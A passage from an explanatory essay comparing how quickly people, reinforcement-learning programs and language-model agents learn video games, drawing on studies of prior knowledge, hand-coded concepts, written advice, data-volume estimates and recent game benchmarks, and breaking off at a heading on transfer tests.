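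An hour of imagined play isn't equivalent to an hour of real play. In Craftax-classic, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, ITC's model predicted every part of the next state correctly only 51 per cent of the time, and such errors accumulate as the imagined game goes on. Adding imagined hours to real ones would therefore produce a total that doesn't measure anything in particular. It makes more sense to report both the amount of real play and the total amount of processing. The amount of real play shows how much a learner depends on the world for information, which matters most when trying things is slow or dangerous. The total amount of processing is better evidence of whether two learners work in the same way, but it isn't known for people.

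### Neurons that play Pong

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs tested whether living cells could learn a simple version of Pong. They grew roughly 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected it to the game. Some electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the activity of cells elsewhere on the chip moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. Cultures with this feedback produced longer rallies within about five minutes, while cultures without it didn't improve.

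A 2025 comparison by Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues found that the neuron cultures improved more than three deep reinforcement learning programs given the same short amount of play. This appears to be the right kind of evidence for comparing how fast they learn, because the neurons have no earlier experience of the world, so prior learning can't explain any advantage over the programs.

But the cultures stayed very bad at Pong, and typically missed after a hit or two. They had no opponent, and the researchers decided which cells would steer the paddle. A deep network has barely begun to learn after a few minutes of play, so it is easy to beat at that stage. With enough play, programs return almost every ball. Kagan and colleagues also described the cells as showing "sentience". Other scientists objected, but the comparison of learning speeds doesn't depend on that claim. The experiment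 is evidence that living neurons can change their activity within minutes in response to feedback, but we can learn very little from it about how a person learns Frostbite.

### Learning method or prior knowledge?

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper called the Frostbite comparison unfair because people and DQN are doing different tasks. People come to a new game after years of solving other problems, many of them similar, while DQN starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. People never start from scratch, so a program that is supposed to learn as people do should also face the problem of how to use what it already knows.

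That is a sensible answer for someone designing a program, but it doesn't test the middle version of the argument. If a person needs 15 minutes and a program needs 200 hours, the person may have a better way of learning, or both may learn in the same way but the person started with more prior knowledge. We can't tell which from the times alone.

Tsividis and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by comparing how fast people and the program were improving when their scores were equal. By then the program has had time to learn to see. But equal scores don't mean equal knowledge. A person with 500 points may already have guessed what the igloo is for, while the program with the same score has only learned to jump on white things.

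People's head start in Frostbite must have been something that let them learn more from each minute, rather than the equivalent of hundreds of hours of earlier play. In Newell and Rosenbloom's fuller power law, a learner with a large E (earlier practice) starts out good and then improves slowly. But people's first games of Frostbite averaged 356 points, only 8 per cent of the tester's score, and they then improved very quickly. Their advantage could have been a better method or general knowledge about how games and objects behave.

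The programs don't really start from nothing either. ITC's designers built in the assumption that things on a screen rarely move far from one moment to the next, which is close to what Lake and colleagues say infants expect of objects. Adding ITC's way of tracking objects to an existing program raised its interquartile mean from 0.99 to 1.09. Researchers have also spent years adjusting their methods on these same 26 games, and the two hours don't include any of that play.

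Byrnes suggests a fairer test, using driving. A general learning program would get the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours at the wheel. To pass, it would have to drive as well as a teenager. Byrnes thinks no existing algorithm could pass, and takes this as evidence of a real difference in how people and programs learn. Others expect that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 might drive that well after a couple of years of real driving. Nobody has run either experiment. Changing what the human knows is much easier, and researchers can do it by disguising the objects in a game or giving players the instructions before they start.

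## Experiments that remove or supply prior knowledge

Lake and colleagues accept that people begin a new game with a large head start over an untrained network, and think this head start is what needs explaining. They also answer a stronger version of the objection that the comparison is unfair. It holds that evolution amounts to an immense training run, so a network might learn games as fast as people if it first trained on enough other tasks. They think researchers should try this but doubt it will work, because ordinary training adjusts only a network's weights, while evolution could also try out new layouts for the brain, over millions of years and with countless dead ends.

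Without settling that dispute, researchers can measure how much the head start matters by taking knowledge away from people or building it into a program.

### Hiding the clues from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) removed prior knowledge by changing how a game looked while keeping its rules and shortest route the same. The player climbs ladders between platforms, fetches a key and takes it to a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Any mistake restarts the game. For each version, the researchers recruited 120 people online and told them only to finish quickly using the arrow keys. Nobody played twice.

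| What the researchers changed | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Dangers looked like coins and ice cream, and the key and door looked dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects became plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
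| Same background, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Ladders looked normal but needed an odd series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| All of the visual clues about objects disappeared | 20 | 40 |

Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about 3 minutes.

The pictures mostly helped people by revealing the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

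When all the visual clues were removed, people moved almost at random and visited nine times as many different game states as in the original game. Many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and the average of 20 minutes may therefore understate how hard the game was.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most general knowledge matters most. They rank first the idea that distinct objects are worth investigating, and second the idea that things that look alike behave alike. They note that babies acquire these ideas in roughly the same order. But the ranking is less secure than it seems, because the version in which no two platforms looked alike also had the confusing background, which added 2.9 minutes on its own. Making the platforms look different added another 2.9 minutes. On these figures, knowing that similar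 things behave alike helped players no more than being able to see where they could stand and climb.

The disguised games might also have been harder for any player, with or without prior knowledge. To check this, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning program on similarly disguised versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for the programs of the time. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the program. When similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many steps. The researchers attributed this to the program's pattern-detecting network layers, which have a little knowledge built in that similar things look alike. These results are averages over only the training runs that succeeded.

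People had also played a version of the smaller game, in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures, and another forty needed 6,500 when the pictures didn't show what things were or where they could walk. The program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding those clues therefore reduced the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to a factor of about 600.

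It doesn't follow that people have a learning method 600 times better, because they still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves something left, and that a game has a goal. Dubey and colleagues got some idea of what losing this knowledge too would be like when they made a version that hid the visual clues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

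Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game with a robot and a princess, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in the empty space. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Programs that have learned from human text can show both effects. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to guess the rules of small grid games. The program earned less reward when the researchers replaced meaningful names with uninformative labels, though a rival program lost less and sometimes did better. The labels didn't fully disguise the games, since the program's output mentioned the well-known set of games they came from in 48 of 50 runs. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) describes text games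 designed with rules that ignore real-world associations, so that a large creature might call for a small weapon. On some of these tasks, the language model Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with nonsense names than with real ones.

### Giving a program the concepts

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did the reverse in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, giving a program called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) some of what people seem to know before they play.

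EMPA starts with a vocabulary for describing games. Objects can stand still, move in a line, wander, chase or flee. When two objects touch, one of 14 kinds of event can follow, such as one object destroying or collecting the other. A player wins or loses when some kind of object runs out. EMPA learns which of these possibilities are true of a new game by cycling through modelling, exploring and planning.

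For modelling, it uses Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

Here θ is a complete description of a game's rules, s is the series of states EMPA has seen, and a is the series of actions it took. The rule multiplies how well a description predicts what happened by how probable that description was before play began. EMPA starts by treating every description in its vocabulary as equally probable, so its only prior knowledge of the rules is which ones the vocabulary can express.

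With ten kinds of object, the vocabulary allows more than 3.6 × 10^37 games. EMPA can narrow these down quickly because it assumes that two kinds of object always affect each other in the same way. If the player's block touches a yellow block and dies, EMPA rules out every description in which yellow blocks are harmless. Ten kinds of object make only 45 pairs, so a few dozen contacts can settle most of the rules.

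To explore, EMPA looks for kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch and plans a route that makes them meet, even if the route is long and earns no points. To plan, it runs the most probable description as a simulator and searches through the simulated futures. It favours those that reach a goal, complete a step towards one, or get closer to one.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, with 20 people playing each game. Every object appeared as a plain block in a random colour. People usually still learned a game within several hundred actions, so they can't have depended on recognising keys or monsters.

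To compare learners, Tsividis and colleagues used a score that combines how much of a game the player finished with how fast:

κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, and one who wins four of the five in the same time scores 0.0032. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score in 79 of the 90 games, and EMPA beat people in about two thirds of them. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In one game, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA and the typical person won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and hadn't won a third after a million.

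This definition of matching people is generous, since it includes programs that need anywhere from a tenth to ten times as much play. But EMPA's behaviour also looked human. Both EMPA and people took direct routes to particular objects and touched deadly ones only a handful of times, while Double DQN touched them hundreds or thousands of times. Unlike people, EMPA didn't know that games usually have only one way to win, so it sometimes kept looking for others.

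EMPA also had advantages over people. It received a list of objects, positions and collisions instead of a picture, and the game waited for its next move. More importantly, the researchers wrote the games in the same language EMPA uses to describe its guesses about the rules, so the true rules were almost always among the possibilities it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues accept that the approach may work less well where the vocabulary doesn't fit the world as closely. EMPA is good evidence that suitable concepts make fast learning possible, but it doesn't show that a program could find those concepts for itself.

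### Passing on advice

People also get prior knowledge by asking someone who has already played. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps by giving written advice to both people and a program. Their 120 participants each played five of ten games similar to EMPA's. A third had only their own experience, a third also read advice from an earlier human player, and a third read advice from the program.

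The program works much like EMPA, with one more term in its rule:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory of the game, E is the player's experience and L is the advice. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed the theory would write exactly that message. Suppose two theories are equally probable given the player's experience, but someone who believes the first, that yellow kills, is five times more likely to write "avoid yellow at all cost" than someone who believes the second. Given that advice, the program assigns the first theory five times the probability of the second.

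With advice from earlier human players, the median number of attempts people needed fell from 4 to 2.25, and the program's fell from 2.5 to 1.25. Warnings about dangers cut deaths by 37 to 67 per cent in four of the games. The program's advice helped people about as much as human advice did.

Advice hardly helped in games that depend on quick reactions, where players can know what to do and still be unable to do it. It could also do harm, and 11 per cent of the human messages contained mistakes. In one game, a person and a program that had each read a false warning about green blocks touched none in their first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times.

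Double DQN won no levels within ten lives. A version of the researchers' program that was given the true rules from the start solved most games in its first life, so most of the full program's difficulty was in learning the rules.

The messages that helped people also tended to help the program, which Colas and colleagues take as a sign that the two combine advice and experience in similar ways. But the correlations were only between 0.16 and 0.24, and a clear and correct message would help almost any learner that can use it, even one that combines advice and experience differently.

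### How much does a child learn before its first game?

The human players in all of these experiments had a lifetime of experience. Samuel Knoche tries to estimate how much such experience helps in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 essay on the website LessWrong. In Knoche's view, most of the difference in how much data people and programs need comes from prior knowledge, brain size, and learning from imagined play, none of which requires a radically new kind of learning.

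Knoche compares the amount of visual data a child receives with the amount of text used to train a language model. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, at roughly 10 bits a second per fibre. Both eyes see much the same scene, so Knoche multiplies one eye's output by 1.2 instead of 2, which gives 12 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds a child spends awake by age 12, that is 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or about 300 terabytes. A large training text has about 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which at 4 bits each is 1.6 × 10^14 bits. On this estimate, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the language model.

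The answer depends heavily on what one counts.

| What the child receives by age 12 | Compared with a language model's training text |
|---|---|
| About 100 million words | About 400,000 times less |
| Signals from the eyes, with text measured as stored on disk | About 4 times more |
| Signals from the eyes, with text measured by its information | About 15 times more |
| An older, higher estimate for the eyes, with a smaller training text | About 170 times more |

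Much of what the eyes send is also repetitive, because a room looks nearly the same from one minute to the next. Knoche's estimate corrects for some of this repetition but not for the kind that lasts minutes or hours.

Byrnes replies that people born blind, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are basically as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. If most of a person's intelligence came from the volume of sensory data, losing most of that data should reduce intelligence far more. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the data, in which case a blind child receives less than a sixth as much as the language model. But Knoche thinks the other senses together might bring in as much data as vision does, in which case a blind child would still receive far more than the model. Byrnes admits that researchers disagree about how to calculate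 this.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in much less language than hearing people, and are no less intelligent. These examples are strong evidence against explaining human learning by the amount of data people take in. They are weaker evidence against explaining it by prior knowledge, since a blind child can learn by touch that objects are solid and stay where one leaves them.

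Knoche's argument about size starts from the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and treats each as equal to one weight in a network. A widely used formula for language models describes how the error falls with the number of weights N and the amount of training data D:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. A bigger model makes the second term smaller, so it can reach the same error with less data. Patel points out that this saving has a limit. When a model has the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, the second term and the data term are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the second term, so the data term could roughly double without raising the error. With the published value of β, about 0.28, this reduces the data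 needed by a factor of only eight or nine (Patel rounds it to ten). By Patel's count, people use thousands to millions of times less data than these models, so size can't explain most of the difference.

Knoche's most striking example of imagined play is Dreamer 4, a program that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. It learned a model of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside that model. This shows that a program can learn a long task without taking any action in the real game. But a person needs to watch far less than 2,500 hours of Minecraft, and the recordings gave the program experience of the same game rather than general knowledge of the world.

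### The driving test

Both sides also argue about driving. Knoche objects to comparing a teenager's 30 hours of practice with the billions of miles behind self-driving cars, because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world. Byrnes agrees that this comparison is unfair, so Byrnes's test first gives the program 18 years of other experience. Byrnes argues that if any known method could pass that test, somebody would already have used it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

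Knoche concedes that a few ideas are still missing, but blames much of the difficulty on the small computers in cars. The one in current Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. Patel's limit doesn't rule this explanation out, because it applies to models whose size and data are already well balanced. A model that is far too small may need vastly more data than a larger one, or never get good enough.

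Knoche also guesses there is a 60 per cent chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive from about two years of real driving. If that means two years without a break, it is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the teenager's practice. But the program wouldn't have had the teenager's 18 years of other experience. Even if Knoche is right, the program would have passed a different test from the one Byrnes proposes.

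Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life. The mileage figures in Knoche's essay support this for Tesla but not for Waymo. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its software take about 330 million hours, or about 3,700 times as long. Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads take only about 75 times as long as the teenager's waking life, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither total is an exact measure of how much driving the company's networks learned from.

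### Where the knowledge comes from, and how learners use it

The driving dispute conflates two questions: where people's prior knowledge comes from, and whether people and programs would learn the same way if they started with the same knowledge.

Some of this prior knowledge could have come from evolution, but Patel argues that the human genome is far too small to contain anything like a trained network. Its three billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. Patel suggests that evolution supplied good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards. The argument about size seems right for detailed knowledge, such as what a key looks like. But EMPA's built-in concepts take up very little space, and combined with its ways of exploring and planning, they let it learn about as fast as people. So the genome could in principle help to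 supply a few very general ideas about objects and causes, and experience could supply the rest. Neither Lake and colleagues nor Tsividis and colleagues take a position on how much of this knowledge is innate.

Knoche and Patel cite different facts about language models when discussing how programs and people would learn from equal knowledge. Knoche notes that a trained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, and concludes that fast learning mostly depends on what the learner already knows. Patel replies that companies still need hundreds of experts to write examples when they train a model in a new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Both can be right, because the model picks up the notation as it reads, without any change to its weights, while training it in a new skill changes them and is slower.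 Neither offers a controlled comparison with people.

Tsividis and colleagues left EMPA's concepts in place and changed how it used them. When they replaced its planned exploration with mostly random actions, it failed badly in games where the player has to do several things in the right order before earning anything. When they removed parts of its planning, it couldn't win even one level of some games. Concepts alone were therefore not enough for fast learning, and EMPA also had to use them to decide what to try next. DQN explores by pressing buttons at random, so in games like these it would probably waste much of a person's prior knowledge even if it had that knowledge.

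## Same-game experiments: people and language-model agents

Researchers wrote EMPA's starting concepts by hand, whereas a language-model agent gets its prior knowledge from training on a very large amount of human writing. It plays by choosing actions based on a description or picture of the game. This comparison with people is fairer than the one with DQN, because both people and the agent know a great deal before they start a new game, though they don't know the same things.

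### Learning from a record of the game

Playing a game normally leaves the agent's weights unchanged. Before each move, the model chooses its action from a text containing its instructions and a record of the game so far, including its observations, its actions, their results and often the reasoning it wrote along the way. If its piece touches an orange square on move 12 and dies, the text includes that event from move 13 onwards, and the model will usually avoid the square. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the agent loses what it learned this way if the text is deleted.

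The harness, the software around the model, controls what goes into this record, and its design greatly affects how well agents play. In *AutoMem* (2026), agents did two to four times better in three long games after researchers improved only their memory, without changing the playing model's weights. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) let GPT-5.6 Sol look back at any earlier screen, which raised its score from 70 to 94 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions.

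### Thirty-two people in a scanner

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 32 adults who each learned six small games while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. The games resemble EMPA's, with every object shown as a coloured square. In one, the player pushes boxes into deadly holes, fetches a key and takes it to a door. In another, the player chases birds, and a caught bird leaves a carcass that turns the next bird to touch it into a predator. Each game had nine levels, and later levels added new rules. People played each level for 60 seconds, then moved on whether or not they had won.

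Botos and colleagues gave the same games to eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Five were Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes, and three were DeepSeek models (V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro). The models received the colours and positions of the objects as text, and general hints about games of this kind. For comparison, the researchers also tested EMPA, EfficientZero V2 and Double DQN, trying 256 settings per game for each of the last two.

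The main measure is the number of steps a player needs before first winning a level. Over many levels, this gives a distribution of step counts for people and one for each program. The researchers compared these distributions using the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a heap of sand along a line, this would be the average distance the sand has to move to turn one heap into the other. They took logarithms of the step counts first, so a change from 50 steps to 100 counts as much as a change from 5,000 to 10,000. With natural logarithms, a program that always needed twice as many steps as people would be at a distance of 0.69.

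| Player | Distance from people | Equivalent factor | Levels solved | Median steps for later wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 75% | 32 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 | 64% | 34 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 22 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 25 | – | 40 |

(The factors assume natural logarithms. EfficientZero V2's distance counts its practice on easier warm-up levels.)

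Without training on these games, the reasoning models won their first levels after about as many steps as people, while the deep reinforcement learning programs' step counts were far from people's. But this distance only includes levels that the player won. V4-Flash had the largest distance of the eight models although it solved 59 per cent of the levels, while the smallest Qwen model came closer to people despite solving only 11 per cent. A program that wins a few easy levels at a human pace and fails all the others can therefore score as very close to people.

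The solve rates have a different problem because people and models played under different rules. A model had to win a level twice in a row before it could go on, so one hard level could keep it from reaching any later ones, whereas a person who got stuck moved on after a minute. That favours people, but they had only that minute, while the models could write as much reasoning as they needed before each move.

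People and models also differed after first winning a level. People's later wins took a median of 32 steps. The models took longer, and Botos and colleagues found that many repeated their first winning route, including its detours. A model that had gone to the door, then the key, then back to the door would do so again, even after its written reasoning had mentioned going straight to the key. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all. The DeepSeek models still took at least 45 steps, so something else must have slowed them down.

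Written reasoning seems to matter a great deal. In a version without it, the models solved only 13 to 31 per cent of the levels, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65 per cent to 18 per cent. This version removed earlier reasoning from the record and also stopped the models from reasoning at all, so it can't show how much they gained from rereading their earlier reasoning.

### What the brain recordings measured

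Botos and colleagues compared the models with brains by giving each model the game states that people had seen and recording its internal activity. They fitted a weighted sum of this activity to the brain recordings from two thirds of the levels and tested it on the rest. In visual areas, predictions from the best reasoning models correlated with the recordings at about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the best of the other programs. The gap was similar, roughly tenfold, in other brain regions. Copies of three Qwen models with random weights did six to seven times worse than the trained versions, so the result depends on what the models had learned from text.

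A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in the signal. That may be stronger than it sounds, because scanner recordings are very noisy and the values are similar to those from earlier work on people listening to stories. Researchers usually estimate the noise by showing several people the same thing, but they could not do that here because no two people played the same game for more than a few moves.

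The brain recordings don't show that people and models learn alike. The models only read the games, and telling them the true rules in advance made no difference to how well they predicted the recordings. Cutting the history they read to a tenth of its length made only a modest difference. Botos and colleagues conclude that the result reflects how the models represent the current state of the game, not planning or learning. It therefore has little bearing on whether brains use something like a program's update rule.

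### Which people should an agent be compared with?

Some of the games that language models play well may have appeared in their training text. To reduce this problem, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 new text games for *Learn2Play Bench*, with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, an office worker gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. Players got five attempts at most of the games and ten at the five hardest, which count three times as much as the others. A score of 100 means the player matched the game's reference score, which is often the best possible.

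The researchers ran eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, in the same harness, OpenCode. They also tried two of the models in harnesses made by those models' developers. For comparison, 21 to 30 college students played each game.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student at each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
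| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Top five students at each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that top people outperform the best agents. This is true of the first column, but the 84.3 for top people combines the scores of whichever student scored highest at each game, who may be different every time. An agent's score is the average of its best attempts in three separate runs. If we pick the luckiest or most gifted of 25 students for each game, we should arguably pick the best of 25 runs too. Opus 5.5's runs on one game had a standard deviation of about ten points. If the spread is similar in every game, its best of 25 runs would probably pass 84.3.

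The best agents scored nearly twice as high as the average student and improved more than twice as much. But this comparison isn't entirely fair either, because the agents could use code and the students couldn't. In one game, the player has to test a machine and predict its output. Opus 5 wrote a program that searched for the hidden formula, and it scored 100 in its last two attempts. The two students with the highest scores in that game made 74 and 57 tests over their first three attempts, then one test between them in the last two. They may have been confident, tired or fed up, though Li and colleagues had given them a reason to try by offering bonuses for the highest scores.

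Whether agents learn faster than people in these games therefore depends on which people they are compared with. An employer choosing between an agent and an ordinary worker would use the average player, while someone asking what human learning can achieve would use the best players. Neither comparison shows whether people and agents learn in the same way. That would require comparing how they behave from one attempt to the next.

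Li and colleagues found that the top three students changed their sequence of actions more between attempts than agents did (a similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.66, where 1 means identical). After a worse attempt, the students set a new personal best on the next one 13 times out of 39, while agents did so 52 times out of 238. But the agents were six versions of Opus 5 that differed in how they carried experience forward, and one carried nothing forward, so it had no information about whether it was repeating itself.

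### Raw records and written lessons

These six versions also provide the most direct test of how a record of earlier attempts affects performance. With nothing carried over between attempts, Opus 5 got 5.1 points worse from early to late attempts, and Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini stayed level. With the complete record, Opus 5 gained 11.4 points, Kimi K3 16.9 and GPT-5 Mini 5.9. The models were the same in both cases, so the record must have made the difference.

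The other four methods turn experience into something shorter, such as lessons, strategies or a list of steps that worked. For Kimi K3, the raw record beat every other method on all four measures Li and colleagues used. With Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini, some summarising methods reached higher best scores than the raw record did. Averaged over the three models, the raw record came third on best score, and first on average score and both measures of improvement.

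A summary can do harm when the agent writes it too early. In a game about making gems, an agent tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. The instructions it later wrote for itself ruled out all fusions of that kind, including ones it had never tried, and its score stayed at 83 for the last three attempts. With the raw record, the agent could have seen that the rule rested on a single failure. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) addresses the same danger of repeating old errors by having the agent store the experience itself, write guidance from it only when a task requires it, and discard that guidance afterwards.

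### From greedy moves to far-sighted ones

Five or ten attempts are very little practice. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) followed players for longer and looked at the quality of their moves as well as their results. They collected 709 games from 32 people, of whom 12 played Four in a Row, 11 played a small version of Othello and 9 played a game about trapping a cat with walls. None had played their game recently, and each finished at least 11 games.

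Each game has an obvious move that is often bad. In Othello, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. Guo and colleagues call a position a greedy trap if the best available move is better than this greedy one by at least a set amount, according to a solver or a search program. They then calculate

Greedy Trap Avoidance = traps in which the player chose a better move than the greedy one / all traps the player met

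Suppose the greedy move in an Othello position is worth −8, the best move is worth +4, and the threshold is 5. The gap of 12 exceeds the threshold, so the position is a trap. A player who chooses a move worth −2 avoids the trap, even though that move isn't very good. Someone playing at random would also avoid many traps, so changes in this measure are more informative than its level.

The median player's avoidance rose within the first ten games of Four in a Row, Othello and the cat game, though less steadily in the cat game. More specific measures improved for almost everyone. All 12 Four in a Row players agreed with the solver more often in their last three games than in their first three. Over the same span, 10 of the 11 Othello players got better at choosing moves in critical positions, and all 9 people in the cat game got better at closing off exits. Players still won hardly any more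 often, because their opponents were strong. The median win rate rose from 0 to 10 per cent in Four in a Row and didn't change in the other two games.

Guo and colleagues also tested four agent designs meant to improve through play, and analysed 75 games of each kind for each design. The agents sometimes improved for a while, then fell back. One agent wrote in its notes for the cat game that it should seal gaps shared by several escape routes, but it didn't do so in time, and the cat escaped through a cell on the top edge. The agent's notes grew by about a tenth after this loss, yet in the next game the cat escaped through the same cell. In Four in a Row, after about 50 games, an agent announced a winning move that wasn't one, apparently because it had worked out the new position wrongly.

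This is the best evidence so far that people keep what they learn from repeated games more reliably than agents do, but it is limited. Guo and colleagues don't name the language model behind the agents, so a stronger model might do much better. At least three of the four designs also rely on written lessons or strategies, and Li and colleagues found that these can preserve mistakes. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found a similar contrast between groups of people and groups of older models. Human groups who received hints about direction needed about 0.9 fewer rounds with each additional game, while the language-model groups showed no clear trend.

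### Results on newer models

Some of these results no longer hold for newer models. In February, *AI GameStore* (2026) reported that leading models scored less than 10 per cent of the human median on its browser games and took 15 to 20 times as long. By October, GPT-5.6 Sol in Han and colleagues' harness had passed the human median on the ten public games. It also beat first-time players on GameWorld, a set of 34 other browser games. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data may have included both sets, which were public before its release.

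Another study from October, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, compares how people and newer agents learn the rules. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played the ARC-AGI-3 games, and collected the written reasoning of agents built on recent Claude and GPT models. After a rule first came into play, people took about 91 actions on average to recognise it, and agents took about 24. Once players knew all the main rules of a level, people needed another 95 actions to finish it, and agents needed 49.

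On these figures, the newer agents were quicker than people at both finding rules and using them, whereas the models in *Reason to Play* were slower than people once they had won a level. But the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Liu and colleagues included only successful runs, and they asked people to describe their thoughts in detail rather than to finish quickly. People may also understand a rule long before they mention it, while an agent's record contains much of its reasoning.

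### Discovering rules and practising

A chess beginner can learn how the pieces move in an afternoon and then spend years getting better. Most of these experiments cover something like that early stage. The people in the scanner had nine minutes for each game, and the students had five or ten attempts. The number of steps to a first win mainly measures how fast a player discovers the rules and how to satisfy them.

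Some models may have little left to learn once they know the rules. *Witness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.8 out of 100 on a set of puzzle games when it was given their normally hidden rules, 34 points higher than with a prompt of the same length that contained only general advice. A second model still had substantial difficulty when it knew the rules. One of Li and colleagues' agents had similar trouble in a game about an inn. It knew which guests couldn't stay in which rooms, but it filled the safe rooms too soon and had none left for the last guest. On its next attempt it held some rooms back. That improvement is closer to what a chess player gains from practice, but it is only one case.

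The evidence on the middle version of the argument is therefore mixed. The better language-model agents come close to people in how much play they need, as that version predicts. But they don't change their weights through repeated play, the process that Plaat and others compare to practice. Double DQN and EfficientZero V2 do learn that way, and they needed far more play. So human-like speed in a new game seems to depend more on prior knowledge and reasoning than on learning by repetition.

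People probably learn in both ways. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) shows that a single neural network can too, either by picking up a rule from its recent input or by gradually changing its weights. The two compete because a network that has already picked up the rule from its input makes fewer errors, and errors drive the weight changes. Similarly, when people hold a new rule in working memory, their brains show smaller prediction errors and they learn less through gradual reinforcement.

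A record is a poor substitute for the slow kind of learning over long periods. In Li and colleagues' games, Opus 5 processed about 3.5 million tokens per attempt with the full record, five times as many as without it. The harness also has to drop the oldest attempts when the text gets too long. Practice, by contrast, reduces how much a chess master has to calculate, because the master recognizes familiar patterns. Botos and colleagues saw one model write long passages of reasoning when something new happened and short ones during routine moves, but its network was the same at the end.

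Agents can also change their weights as they work. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) added two kinds of weight update to learning in context, on coding and database tasks rather than games. One kind raised success on both sets of tasks. The other helped a little on the database tasks, but on the coding tasks it made agents submit more wrong answers and succeed less often. An agent that learned both in context and through weight updates over thousands of games would resemble a person practising chess much more closely than any of the agents in these experiments.

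## Transfer tests: changed games and other skills

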